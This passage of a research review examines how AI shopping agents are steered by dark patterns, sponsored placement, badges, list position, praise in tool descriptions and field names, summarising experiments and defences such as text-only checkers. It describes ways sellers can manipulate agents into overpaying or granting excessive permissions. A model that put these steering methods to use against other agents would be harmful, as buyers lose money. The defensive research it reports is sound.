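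For changes to the cart, the form of the input made little difference. GPT-5.1 accepted the inflated total every time, whether it had only a screenshot or the accessibility tree as well. Shi and colleagues also tested rules for checking the cart and the total before paying. The rules cut missed add-ons from 100% to 11–27%, but GPT-5.1 then completed only 9% of those tasks, down from 53%, so much of the improvement apparently came from not buying anything. Even with the rules, agents accepted the inflated total 75–100% of the time. These results favour the software checks on checkout replies described earlier, which don't depend on a language model to carry them out.

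### Newer models, and shops that tell no lies

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.6, in nine simulated marketplaces. Each request had exactly one best product. The researchers then added eight common sales techniques, such as sponsored placement, biased ranking and fees that appear late, all favouring other products. They falsified nothing, and an agent could find every relevant fact before paying. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time without the techniques and 17.3% with them.

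The techniques that changed a product's position hurt the agent's choices most. With all techniques off, GPT-5.6 Sol on its low reasoning setting always found the best product in the general store. Sponsored placement alone cut this rate to 63%, biased ranking to 75% and late fees to 83%. Each of the other five techniques, including scarcity claims and preselected extras, lowered it by at most 10 percentage points. When the researchers moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot near the top, purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60. Agents had already visited its page in 45 of the 60 runs before the move, so being easier to find explains only part of the increase.

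In a larger store, with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol on its high setting chose the best product in 90% of neutral runs. With the sales techniques on, it failed in all 50 runs and never went past the first page of results. An API also has to return products in some order. An agent could fetch all 2,112 records and sort them itself, but only if the shop allows it. This should be much quicker than reading 88 pages.

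Newer models resisted steering better. On the low reasoning setting, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 almost never found the best product when steered away from it, while GPT-5.5 found it 12% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. With more reasoning, Sol found it 90% of the time in the general store.

Cuvin and colleagues had found the reverse with older models. As one family of open models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters, the success rate of dark patterns rose from 39% to 74%. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more raised the rate from 38% to 71%, but more reasoning had no clear effect on OpenAI's o3.

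Part of this is probably the same effect that made Agent-E look safe. A better model gets far enough to be tricked more often, while the smallest open model completed only 12% of its tasks and, in roughly half or more of its runs, neither reached the goal nor fell for the pattern. But sometimes the reasoning itself led a model to fall for the pattern. With little room to reason, Gemini dismissed the pop-up for Air Fryer B as "classic marketing" and chose another product. With more room, it closed the pop-up, later considered whether the promotion might point to a worthwhile product, and chose Air Fryer B.

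Reasoning may also make agents less susceptible to some tricks and more susceptible to others. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,600 agents in a simulated grocery shop, using six models that included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On average, more reasoning reduced the influence of defaults but increased that of social cues. The larger models accounted for most of the improvement on defaults, and the smaller ones for most of the added harm from social cues, which product records can also contain.

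Better software around the model can help without any change by the shop. Li and colleagues had the agent write down the buyer's criteria before browsing, and gave it a tool to check, before paying, that it had searched enough and settled the important facts. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score in the larger store from 0% to 80%, whereas similar advice in a prompt raised it to only 13%. Ordinary pages might therefore provide some of the benefit people expect from structured data, although the runs took about 2.6 times as long.

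### A checker that never sees the page

Of these experiments, *Visual Authority Drift* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to taking the picture away. It tested how agents grant permissions during tasks such as uploading one photo or paying for an order. On each page, the agent could grant only what the task needed, grant more, or refuse. At the checkout, for example, the right choice was to allow the payment password for this order only. The options and their effects stayed the same, and the experiment changed only whether the page highlighted one option, selected it in advance, or did both.

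The tests covered two open Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT6-Luna, the most recent model in any of these experiments. The table shows the share of runs with the correct permission for tasks that needed only one permission.

| Version of the page | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 82% | 72% | 88% |
| Excessive permission highlighted | 40% | 20% | 64% |
| Excessive permission preselected | 38% | 12% | 46% |
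| Both | 26% | 12% | 40% |
| Both, with a text-only checker | 96% | 100% | 100% |

With both cues and no checker, the agents still completed 98–100% of the tasks, so a user would see a finished order and no sign of a problem. Preselection did more harm than highlighting, though for the older Qwen model the difference was only two points.

Highlighting was far more effective here than in the tests by Guo et al. and Tang et al., probably because the task, as with the air fryers, didn't rule out the seller's choice. An agent can reject a highlighted subscription because nobody asked for one, but it can grant an excessive permission and still upload the photo.

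The checker is a second copy of the agent's model. The agent copies the options from the page as text and proposes one. The checker receives the user's request, the list and the proposal, but not the page, and makes its own choice. If the two choices differ, both try again. If they still differ, the agent uses the checker's choice.

The improvement seems to come more from giving the checker the list of options than from hiding the picture. When Wang and colleagues tried a checker that saw neither the page nor the list, Qwen3.5-9B completed tasks with the correct permission 56% of the time, averaged over all versions of the page, compared with 57% with no checker. Adding the list raised this to 87%, and letting both sides reconsider raised it to 97%. GPT6-Luna didn't need a separate checker. When told to work out the minimum permission and check its own choice, it was right 98–100% of the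 time on pages that favoured the excessive permission, even though it could still see the picture.

An API would give the agent a list of options from the start, which supports the case for structured data. But the checker's list was probably cleaner than those many shops would provide. It didn't show which option the page had preselected, so the checker never saw the default directly. A checkout reply can include a default, such as a preselected delivery option. The agent also labelled each option as minimum, broad or a refusal, whereas a shop would write its own labels.

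The checker also had trouble with more complicated choices. When a task needed two permissions, Qwen3.5-9B with the checker completed it correctly at most 30% of the time, and never on the neutral page. GPT6-Luna completed it correctly every time, except where the page required extra confirmations. A small model may therefore be unable to handle a real checkout, where it must settle delivery, insurance and marketing consent at once, even when it has a list.

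None of these experiments gave an agent the same offer through an API, so we can't tell from their failure rates how much deception an API would prevent. An agent that overlooks a ticked box on a page might notice the same default in a short API reply, or it might accept it there too. Wang's agents also compiled their own list from everything visible on the page, whereas a shop's API would send only the options and details the shop chose to include.

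## The same shop as a page and as data

To isolate the effect of an API, an experiment has to keep the products fixed and vary only how the agent receives them. Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues did this in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* with ACES, a simulated shop that presents the same eight products either as a web page or as a list of records. They measured how strongly badges, position, price and ratings influenced the agent's choice in each format. Steiner and colleagues compared several ways for agents to access their four electronics shops and measured how well the agents found what the buyer had asked for. Neither team planted any lies, so these experiments bear only indirectly on deception.

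### Eight products in two formats

In the page version of ACES, the agent sees a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and puts one in the cart. The products are real Amazon products in eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. The agent gets a deliberately vague request, such as one for a good toothpaste, and has to judge what would suit a typical person.

In the data version, the agent receives a ranked list in JSON, a common text format for structured data, and replies with the number of its choice and a short reason. There are no pictures. In the format that Besbes and colleagues used, the headphones from the earlier example might look like this:

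```
{ "product_number": 3,
  "title": "Wireless over-ear headphones, black",
  "price": 79.00,
  "rating": 4.8,
  "num_reviews": 2310,
  "sponsored": false,
  "overall_pick": true,
  "scarcity_tag": false }
```

For each trial, the team shuffled the products and randomly raised or lowered their prices, ratings and review counts. It put a "Sponsored" label on one to four products, an "Overall Pick" badge on one of the rest and a label such as "Only 3 remaining" on another. A badge therefore carried no information about quality, and any extra sales came from the badge itself. The team used the same random variations in both formats.

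The main tests covered Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model made between 3,700 and 4,000 choices on the page. In JSON, Claude and GPT-4.1 made 4,000 each, but Gemini made only 800, so its JSON results are less certain.

To separate the influences, the team fitted a conditional logit model, a standard tool for studying how people choose from a fixed set of options. It gives each product a score and converts the scores into chances:

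```
score  =  position + badges
          + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews)
          + a constant for that product

chance of being chosen  =  exp(score) / total of exp(score) for all eight products
```

The logarithm, ln, makes a 10% price rise count the same for toothpaste as for a washing machine. The constant covers everything else about the product, such as its brand. The team estimated the remaining numbers, called coefficients, from the agents' choices. The price coefficient, a, is negative because agents are less likely to choose a product when its price is higher.

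When Claude chose from the page, the "Overall Pick" badge added 1.060 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by exp(1.060), or about 2.9. A product with a 10% chance has odds of 1 to 9, so the badge raises them to 2.9 to 9, or a 24.3% chance.

### Labels and ratings

The table applies the same conversion to other changes. Each cell shows how a 10% chance changes, first on the page and then in JSON. Besbes and colleagues published every row except the one for scarcity, which follows from their coefficients in the same way.

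| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% → 58.4% | 19.9% → 55.6% | 42.6% → 72.7% |
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% → 5.4% | 8.0% → 1.8% | 7.9% → 8.9% |
| Scarcity label | 9.3% → 5.4% | 9.1% → 7.0% | 7.3% → 5.5% |
| Rating 0.1 higher | 15.4% → 22.7% | 20.3% → 25.7% | 16.0% → 16.4% |

The badge had a much larger effect in JSON than on the page. In JSON it was only a true-or-false field, with no colour or prominent placement, and the record gave no information about who had awarded it or why. Trusting it may be reasonable, because a real platform might award such a badge to products with good sales and few returns. But an agent that sees only `overall_pick: true` can't tell whether the platform chose the product for those reasons or because it was the most profitable.

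The format may account for some of the increase. A page shows a badge only on products it applies to, while every JSON record includes the field, so the agent reads seven explicit "false" values beside the one "true". The experiment didn't test records that omitted the field unless it was true.

Scarcity labels did not help the seller in either format. On the page, their effect on Claude and GPT-4.1 was too small to distinguish from zero, and in JSON they made all three models less likely to choose the product. A shop that sends these agents "only 3 left" may be losing sales with a tactic that works on people.

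The "Sponsored" label also reduced a product's chance of being selected. The effect was largest for GPT-4.1 in JSON, where a 10% chance fell to 1.8%, and was not statistically significant for Gemini in JSON. An agent that discounts advertising this heavily helps the buyer if the data includes the label, but it also gives platforms that sell advertising a strong reason to omit the label. The Universal Commerce Protocol's specification has no field for the label in its standard search reply.

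Ratings matter more directly for deception. An extra 0.1 on the rating helped a product more in JSON than on the page with Claude and GPT-4.1, and about equally in both formats with Gemini. The ratings were random numbers, but the agents still responded to them. A seller who bought enough fake reviews to raise a rating from 4.6 to 4.7 would presumably get the same benefit, which would be larger in structured data with Claude and GPT-4.1.

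### Position in the list

Position still affected which product the agents chose when they received data instead of a page, though the favoured position differed between models. The next table shows how often an agent would choose each position if all eight products were identical, calculated from the published coefficients. An agent with no preference for position would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

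| Place | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on the page | 27% (top row, second) | 37% (top row, first) | 20% (top row, third) |
| Worst on the page | 3% (bottom row, first) | 4% (bottom row, third) | 6% (bottom row, second) |
| Best in JSON | 30% (first) | 27% (first) | 22% (third) |
| Worst in JSON | 4% (eighth) | 8% (seventh) | 8% (fourth) |

In JSON, the gap between the best and worst positions narrowed considerably for GPT-4.1 but hardly changed for Claude. Claude's preference became simpler, with the first product doing best, the last doing worst, and a fairly steady decline in between. Whoever orders the results can exploit that pattern without knowing anything about screen layout.

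These preferences don't carry over reliably to other shops. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) tested agents in a web shop with three products at a time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the first-listed product 16 percentage points less often, but the difference was not statistically significant. DeepSeek R1 chose it 37 points less often. A platform that wanted to steer agents by position would need to test each model in its own shop.

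### What the badge is worth in money

The larger percentages in JSON alone don't prove that the badge became more important. Scores in a logit model have no natural unit, so if an agent's choices become less random, all the coefficients tend to grow together, even if the agent's priorities stay the same. This seems to be part of what happened, since Claude's price coefficient grew in size from 1.623 to 2.575 and its rating coefficient from 4.913 to 9.701.

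One likely reason is that agents misread pages. In a simpler page test, all eight products were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 higher. Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 29% of the time and the older GPT-4o 72% of the time. In some of their explanations, the agents treated the products as identical. In similar tests with one cheaper product, some agents noticed the lower price and dismissed it as a display error. An agent that reads the rating as data, such as `"rating": 4.7`, is less likely to miss it.

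Dividing the badge coefficient by the size of the price coefficient cancels any growth that the two have in common. It also gives an answer in money, namely how much more a seller could charge for a product with the badge and still sell as many:

```
price rise  =  exp(badge coefficient / size of price coefficient) − 1

Claude, page:  exp(1.060 / 1.623) − 1  =  exp(0.653) − 1  =   92%
Claude, JSON:  exp(2.538 / 2.575) − 1  =  exp(0.986) − 1  =  168%
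```

Besbes and colleagues published the page figure, and the JSON figure is a new calculation from their coefficients. For a $10 tube of toothpaste, the badge would offset a price of about $19 on the page and $27 in JSON.

In JSON, the badge's worth rose above 92%, the level it would have stayed near if its influence had simply carried over. If the badge had depended on its appearance, its worth would have fallen towards zero. Because the badge's effect grew relative to that of price, Claude's more consistent choices can't fully explain why the badge had a stronger effect.

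The same calculation gives a different result for position. In the next table, the figures for both labels on the page come from the team, and the rest are new calculations. A minus sign means the seller would have to cut the price to keep its sales.

| Change, page → JSON | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" badge | +92% → +168% | +65% → +178% | +138% → +253% |
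| "Sponsored" label | −8% → −23% | −14% → −53% | −11% → −5% |
| Best place instead of worst | +260% → +118% | +287% → +68% | +77% → +52% |

For all three models, a product's position influenced the choice less, relative to price, in JSON than on the page. The data format therefore weakened one way of steering an agent, but the remaining effect is large. An agent that chose the first record because it came first could still cost its user a lot of money.

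The exact percentages are not very reliable. About two-thirds of the prices in the trials lay between 26% below and 35% above the original, so a rise of 168% is far outside what the agents usually saw. The request also gave them no reason to care much about price. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026) measured such trade-offs more directly, by raising the price of one of two matched products until the agent chose it only half the time. When the products were identical, being listed first offset a price increase of at most 3.2% for the models that responded to price. That test had two options and a single visible difference, which probably explains much of the gap between the results.

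They also warn that a price equivalent reflects both the strength of a cue and the agent's sensitivity to price, so a badge can look more valuable just because the agent is less sensitive to price. This applies to Claude in ACES, whose price coefficient grew less in JSON than its rating coefficient did. Measured against ratings, the badge's value for Claude rose from 0.22 points on the page to 0.26 in JSON, a much smaller rise than in price terms. It rose from 0.10 to 0.21 points for GPT-4.1 and from 0.35 to 0.56 for Gemini. The badge therefore gained value against both price and ratings for all three models.

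### What the buyer's instructions can do

The original request was so vague that agents had little basis for choosing a product except ratings, prices and labels. Besbes and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt. In one, they told the agent to ignore position and judge products only on their descriptions, prices, ratings, reviews and "perhaps tags". In the other, they added that the user was price sensitive.

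Telling agents to ignore position didn't work very well. In JSON, the coefficient for first place fell only from 2.010 to 1.947 for Claude and from 1.078 to 0.743 for GPT-4.1. The same prompt reduced the badge's effect more, perhaps because its phrase "perhaps tags" made labels sound optional. With this prompt, the badge raised a 10% chance of being chosen to 33% for Claude, 27% for GPT-4.1 and 40% for Gemini, well below the earlier 56–73%.

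Adding that the user was price sensitive more than doubled Claude's price coefficient in JSON, to 6.206, and nearly quadrupled GPT-4.1's, to 9.287. The badge then raised a 10% chance to only 14% for Claude and 11% for GPT-4.1, but to 22% for Gemini. GPT-4.1's preference for the first record disappeared, while Claude's shrank but remained substantial.

Explaining what they want therefore protects buyers from a badge better than choosing an agent that reads data. This may also explain why trust signals such as badges and ratings had so little effect on their own in Li and colleagues' marketplaces, where every request had exact criteria.

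However, when asked for a low price, both agents gave much less weight to buyers' ratings. In JSON, Claude's rating coefficient fell from 9.701 to 3.273 and GPT-4.1's from 11.373 to 3.114. An agent that puts price first is also an easy target for a shop that lists headphones at $79 and adds the handling fee at checkout. ACES ended when the agent chose a product, so it couldn't test this.

### Rewriting the product title

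Sellers can also respond to agents. In another part of ACES, the team picked one product at random from each category and asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite its title so that a shopping agent would choose it more often. GPT-4.1 saw the page, the product's features and the sales of all eight products in 200 earlier trials. Its instructions prohibited invented features and irrelevant keywords. The team then ran 200 more trials with only the title changed.

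Rewriting the product's title raised its share of sales by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. However, the new title made no statistically significant difference in three-quarters of the combinations of product category and model. In the rest, gains reached as high as 23.6 points, for a phone cover with Gemini.

Some of the rewrites were quite ordinary. One desk pad had a long title that began "Leather Desk Pad Protector". The new one moved "Non-Slip" and "Waterproof" towards the front, added "Large" and specified that the leather was PU, a synthetic material, which if anything made the title more accurate. Sales rose by 21.8 points with GPT-4.1, about 5 with Claude and 2 with Gemini, though the Gemini change was not significant.

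Rewriting titles this way is persuasion, not deception, and it may have helped some buyers find a suitable product. But it shows that a seller can profit from experimenting on agents without changing the page layout. The team tested the rewritten titles only on the page, so the gains in JSON could be larger or smaller. Still, every product feed has a title field, and a seller could make far more than one attempt.

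### Four ways into the same shops

ACES gives the agent eight products and asks it to choose. Real shopping agents must first find the products, often across several shops, and this is where the work of Steiner and colleagues is more useful. Their benchmark, WebMall, has 91 tasks, such as finding every offer for a particular processor or the cheapest white Xbox with enough storage. The team gave agents four kinds of access to the same four shops:

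- **Shop pages.** The agent browsed by clicking and typing. It read the accessibility tree without screenshots, because images had lowered its performance in earlier tests.
- **Extracted text.** The agent searched the text crawled from the shops in advance, then opened the details of promising products.
- **MCP.** Each shop offered its own tools and its own record format.
- **NLWeb.** This extension of MCP adds an "ask" tool that accepts questions in ordinary language. All the shops replied with the same field names, taken from the shared vocabulary schema.org.

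The results below are averages across four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Measure | Shop pages | Extracted text | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with exactly the right result | 57% | 68% | 62% | 64% |
| F1, clearly specified product | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| F1, vague request | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
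| F1, cheapest offer | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| F1, cart and checkout | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Tokens per task | 241,000 | 47,000 | 140,000 | 71,000 |
| Seconds per task | 291 | 50 | 62 | 53 |

Agents gained most from bypassing the web pages when the buyer knew exactly what to look for, or when the agent had to fill a cart and pay. Agents that browsed the pages often got stuck on navigation and forms. Even on cart and checkout tasks, the results depended heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 completed all of them on the ordinary pages but only 73% through MCP, whereas GPT-5 completed 67% on the pages and 93% through MCP.

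Using one vocabulary for all shops, as NLWeb does, cut the tokens agents used to about half of what they used with MCP, while overall accuracy stayed nearly the same. For the same Canon camera, one shop's MCP record put the price in `priceInfo` under `current`, and another's put it in `financial_details` under `cost_amount`. The similar accuracy suggests that the agents coped with such differences.

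Consistently formatted records could also contradict themselves. Steiner and colleagues show a sample MCP record for that camera with a status of "In stock" and a leftover count of 0. Nobody intended to deceive, and the shop's software may not have tracked quantities, but a buyer's agent would have to guess which field was correct.

### Finding the cheapest offer

Structured access brought no clear gain in finding the cheapest offer, although comparing prices should be the easiest case for structured data because every price is a number in its own field. Agents using MCP were barely better at this than browsing agents, and those using NLWeb were slightly worse. With GPT-5, browsing agents gave exactly the right answer in 75% of these tasks, compared with 72% for extracted text, 69% for MCP and 65% for NLWeb. There were only 26 such tasks, so the difference between 75% and 65% amounts to two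 or three tasks and is weak evidence that structured access did harm.

Sorting prices was a small part of the job. The agent first had to retrieve every offer that met the buyer's requirements, and the shops' search tools returned products based on how closely their text resembled the query. One shop's MCP tool allowed sorting by price, but another's didn't. A well-formatted price doesn't help the agent find the cheapest suitable laptop if that laptop never appears in the results. A shop could hide its cheapest products this way without putting a false value in any field.

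Agents also had trouble judging the records they did retrieve. Steiner and colleagues counted errors for GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. With the structured MCP interface, the two models returned 330 wrong products, including some that failed the buyer's requirements or cost too much, compared with 96 when they used extracted text. They missed fewer correct products with MCP, 99 compared with 147.

Steiner and colleagues presented a shorter version of the study, which used only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, at a conference in April 2026. On the cheapest-offer tasks, extracted text scored 0.77, compared with 0.66 for shop pages, 0.65 for MCP and 0.67 for NLWeb. Extracted text was the only interface that clearly helped with prices, and it didn't need a structured record from the shop.

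### Text that the reader extracts

Extracted text had the best overall accuracy and used the fewest tokens. Much of the gain in speed and accuracy seems to come from removing the page layout. This matters for the argument about deception because the company running the agent can do the extraction itself, without waiting for merchants to publish a feed or trusting them to choose the right fields.

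The method worked without the shops' help only for search. To let the agents buy anything, the researchers gave them ready-made cart and checkout functions. On the open web, an agent would need the merchant's API to check out, or would have to return to the page, where pre-ticked boxes and fees added late in the purchase are most likely to appear. Some sites also block crawlers, and a crawled price can be out of date by the time someone wants to buy.

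Extraction also leaves sales claims in place. In the sample that Steiner and colleagues show, the crawler removed the page's menu but kept a banner from the top, so the camera's description begins with "Limited Time Offer – Shop Now!" The MCP and NLWeb records for the camera at other shops have no such banner, though they include the sellers' own descriptions. A more careful extractor could delete phrases like this one and keep useful warnings that a shop would prefer to omit from its API. Someone would have to decide which phrases are pressure and which are information, because some offers really are available for a limited time.

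WebMall can't show how well structured data or agent interfaces protect buyers from deception, because its shops contained no planted tricks. The browsing agent also didn't receive screenshots, so the size or colour of a button could not have misled it. The benchmark would be much more informative if it added a dishonest shop to the four honest ones, with the same false claims in its pages and its records.

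### Evidence from newer models

All the ACES and WebMall figures above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and preferences can change quickly. When Google replaced a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final one, the model went from slightly avoiding the top row to clearly favoring it, although the shop was the same. A later poster by Besbes and colleagues, which includes GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, still reports that "Sponsored" labels reduce selection, that platform badges increase it and that position effects vary between models. It gives no coefficients, so it doesn't show whether badges still have a larger effect in JSON.

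Buecheler and colleagues ran a small independent test of format on Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. A sentence about strong sales was worth 2.0% of the price when Jev received two product cards as ordinary text, and 10.8% when it received the same cards as a structured object. The test covers one unusual model and one kind of claim, but the change is in the same direction as for the badges in ACES.

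Structured fields can also reduce bias. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how agents choose between tools from their listings, and found that structured fields cut one small model's bias toward the second listing from 71 to 20 percentage points. Because the bias favoured the second listing, moving a tool to the top would not have helped it. This reduction is closer to the ACES results for position, which lost some of its influence relative to price.

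Li and colleagues tested only shop pages, but one of their findings should also apply to structured data because it concerns the wording of the buyer's request. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol for products such as a laptop with low weight and long battery life, without ranking the two preferences. In 45 of 50 runs, of the products it had inspected, it bought the best one on the preference mentioned first. When they swapped the order, it again bought the best one on the preference mentioned first in 41 of 50 runs. The agent treated the order as a ranking, and no change to the shop's data would correct that.

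## Sales language and false claims inside structured records

Nobody in the ACES or WebMall experiments rewrote a structured record to win a sale. Real sellers will, because they earn money whenever an agent picks them. Agents often have little other information to use. Before an agent calls a tool through MCP, it sees the tool's name, description and parameters (the fields it has to fill in, such as a search term or a delivery address), but not the program behind them. If three merchants each offer a search tool, the agent chooses between them using only what the merchants wrote about their own tools.

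### Praise in tool descriptions

*Advertising to Agents* measured how much sales language in a tool's description affects an agent's choice. In each trial, an agent received a request and two tool listings, and had to call exactly one tool. The listings had the same core text and differed in one respect, such as an added phrase of praise. Every trial ran with the listings in both orders, so that position wouldn't distort the result. The main tests used two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, on tasks such as checking the weather, searching the web and sending email.

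The praise contained no numbers and no claims about what the tool could do. The table shows how many percentage points each phrase added to a tool's selection rate, and the effect of a checkable technical detail.

| Added text | Example | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlative | "A world-class weather forecast tool" | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity | "A popular weather forecast tool among agent developers" | +18 | +16 |
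| Authority | "Vouched for by well-known software architects" | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome | "Leave your users delighted" | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable detail | "Forecast grid resolution 9 km" | +28 | +40 |

Adding all four kinds of praise raised a tool's selection rate from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini. Some of the smaller effects in the table could be due to chance. The combined effect persisted in tasks the study had reserved for a final check, at 35 percentage points for nano and 31 for mini.

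The checkable detail did about as well as a single superlative, so a seller gains no more by publishing a real measurement than a rival does by writing "world-class". In an earlier, less controlled round, adding invented statistics and endorsements to a description already full of praise brought no further gain, though with three of the four models there was little room left for one. Sellers may therefore get most of the benefit of lying without writing anything false.

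List position mattered even more. When the two listings were identical, both models chose the first about 86% of the time, a 72-point lead over the second. In the earlier round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the second listing 79% of the time. A registry (a public directory of tools) can keep any one seller from always getting the best position by shuffling the list for each request. Shuffling spreads the agent's mistakes evenly among the sellers, but it doesn't help the agent choose well. A shop with thousands of products can't shuffle them all without burying the ones that match the request. It would have to shuffle only the near-equal matches, and somebody would have to decide which those are.

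### When praise sells the wrong tool

Praise in a listing does the most harm when it leads a model to choose a tool that can't do the job. Whether it did so depended on the kind of shortcoming. When the task was to find the weather in Nairobi, neither model ever chose a tool that covered only the United States, however much praise its listing contained. But when the weaker tool's numeric limit was too small for the task, praise raised nano's rate of choosing it from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%.

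Errors were most common when the comparison took some arithmetic. In one task, the user had a 300 MB file, and one tool accepted files up to 5 MB while the other accepted up to 2 GB. Nano chose the 5 MB tool half the time without praise and 80% of the time with it. When an email had 120 recipients and the weaker tool allowed 3, praise raised the error rate only from 0% to 20%. Shopping often requires conversions, such as when an airline limits bag sizes in centimetres and a shop lists them in inches.

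The study then moved the limits out of the prose and into separate fields. A structured listing for the weaker email tool might look like this:

```
purpose:         send email
max_recipients:  3
sales_text:      (the provider's praise)
```

For numeric limits, nano's correct choices rose from 49% with praise in prose to 88% with fields and no sales text. That comparison changes both the format and the sales text. The next table separates the two changes and shows how often nano chose the tool that could do the job.

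| Where the limit appeared | No praise | Praise on the weaker tool |
|---|---|---|
| In prose | 84% | 49% |
| In its own field | 88% | 75% |

Without praise, fields made little difference because nano could already compare most of the numbers in ordinary sentences. With praise, fields raised its correct choices from 49% to 75%. Removing the praise raised correct choices by 35 points in prose but by only 13 when the records had structured fields, so the fields helped mainly by making the praise less distracting.

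The structured fields themselves did not help mini. It chose correctly 89% of the time with praise in prose, 87% with praise beside structured fields, and 100% with the praise removed. This is discouraging for product feeds such as OpenAI's, which also put the seller's prose beside typed fields.

Withholding the sales text until the agent has chosen is therefore the better way to deal with praise, and a registry or AI service could do this without the seller's cooperation. But it would first need to extract details such as battery life into fields, and would then repeat the seller's claims in a form that looks more official.

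### Why sellers would keep doing it

*Advertising to Agents* also explains with a simple model why sellers won't give up praise voluntarily. Suppose praise multiplies a tool's odds by *k*. In a choice between two otherwise equal tools, if only one has praise, its share is:

```
share  =  k / (k + 1)

nano:  23 / 24  =  96%
mini:  10 / 11  =  91%
```

If both sellers add praise, each seller's share of the traffic goes back to 50%. With nano, a seller gains 46 points by adding praise whatever the rival does, going from 50% to 96% if the rival has none and from 4% to 50% if it has some. Both sellers therefore pay for praise, and neither gains traffic. With nano, adding praise is worthwhile until it costs 92% of what an equal share of the traffic is worth, and few phrases cost that much.

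Labels and warnings did less than removing the text. In the earlier round, a "Sponsored" label lowered the selection rate of the sales-heavy tool by 26 to 34 points with four of five models and by 3 points with DeepSeek-V3. Four of the five still chose the labelled tool more than half the time. Such a label also applies only to paid placement, so it doesn't cover sellers who praise their own products for free. A warning in the agent's instructions that some tools were commercial partners clearly affected only one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which chose the promoted tool 12 points less often.

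### From tool registries to shops

The main tests cover two small models choosing between two tools, with no prices, brands or customer ratings to weigh against the praise. The study also separated numeric limits from other kinds only after seeing the data, so the result of that comparison needs repeating. In the earlier round, all five larger models also favoured a sales-heavy description over a neutral one, from about 68% of the time for Claude to 95% for DeepSeek-V3. The sales-heavy descriptions were longer, however, and contained words such as "fastest" that suggest a real advantage.

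In a shop, the effect of praise is probably well below 43 points. When Besbes and colleagues had a model rewrite product titles in ACES, sales rose by only about 3 to 6 points on average. But product text can clearly influence agents. In earlier work that *Advertising to Agents* reviews, Filandrianos and colleagues found that edits based on human cognitive biases could raise or lower how often a model recommended a product. Kumar and Lakkaraju raised a product's chances by adding a specially constructed string of text. When Faghih and colleagues combined assertive wording, claims of active maintenance and usage examples in a tool's description, two models used the edited tool more than ten times as often.

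### The names of the fields

Parameters are meant to specify how to call a tool, but they also affect whether an agent calls it. In *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) examined 367,174 tool records from five public registries. Tools that do the same job often had the same name but different parameters. The 169 records named `send_email` had 78 different parameter sets.

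The researchers then tested five models on five tasks, including sending an email and placing an order. They changed one part of a listing at a time and analysed the choices with the same kind of logit model as ACES. Among the statistically significant effects, the median factor by which a tool's odds of being chosen changed was about 46 for changes to the parameters, 6 for a fuller description and 4 for a different server name. These factors are this report's calculations from the published coefficients.

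Renaming a single field could greatly change how often models chose a tool. When two email tools were otherwise identical, renaming one tool's `to` field as `recipient_id` cut its selection rate to 1–10%. Renaming it as `receiver` left the rate at 35–51%, fairly close to an even split. The models probably took `recipient_id` to mean an account number instead of an email address, since the drop disappeared when both fields had the same written explanation.

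Models also tended to choose tools with several separate fields over tools with one grouped field. Given two order-placing tools, GPT-5.4 mini chose the one with separate fields 97% of the time. When only the tool or server names differed, all five models mostly chose by position, picking the first-listed tool in 92–100% of order trials.

A merchant could lose orders to an equally good rival because of what a programmer named a field, without any deception or even persuasion in the usual sense. If all merchants used one vocabulary, such as the Universal Commerce Protocol's, this difference between them should mostly disappear, though the experiment didn't test that.

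Explicit requirements protected the user much better than neutral wording. One email tool had an extra, optional field for sending a copy to someone else. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models chose that tool 45–63% of the time and mostly followed list order. When the request asked for a copy, all five models chose it in every valid trial, even when it was listed second. The protection weakened if the same tool also used `recipient_id`. Three models then chose it only 53–67% of the time, although it was the only tool that could do what the user wanted.

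Li, Qiao and Gao never ran the tools, so the models had to rely on the listings. A tool that listed a copy field and then ignored it would have been chosen just as often. So would a tool with false numeric limits in *Advertising to Agents*, which recommends that registries verify their fields but doesn't test any way of doing so.

### What a signed purchase proves

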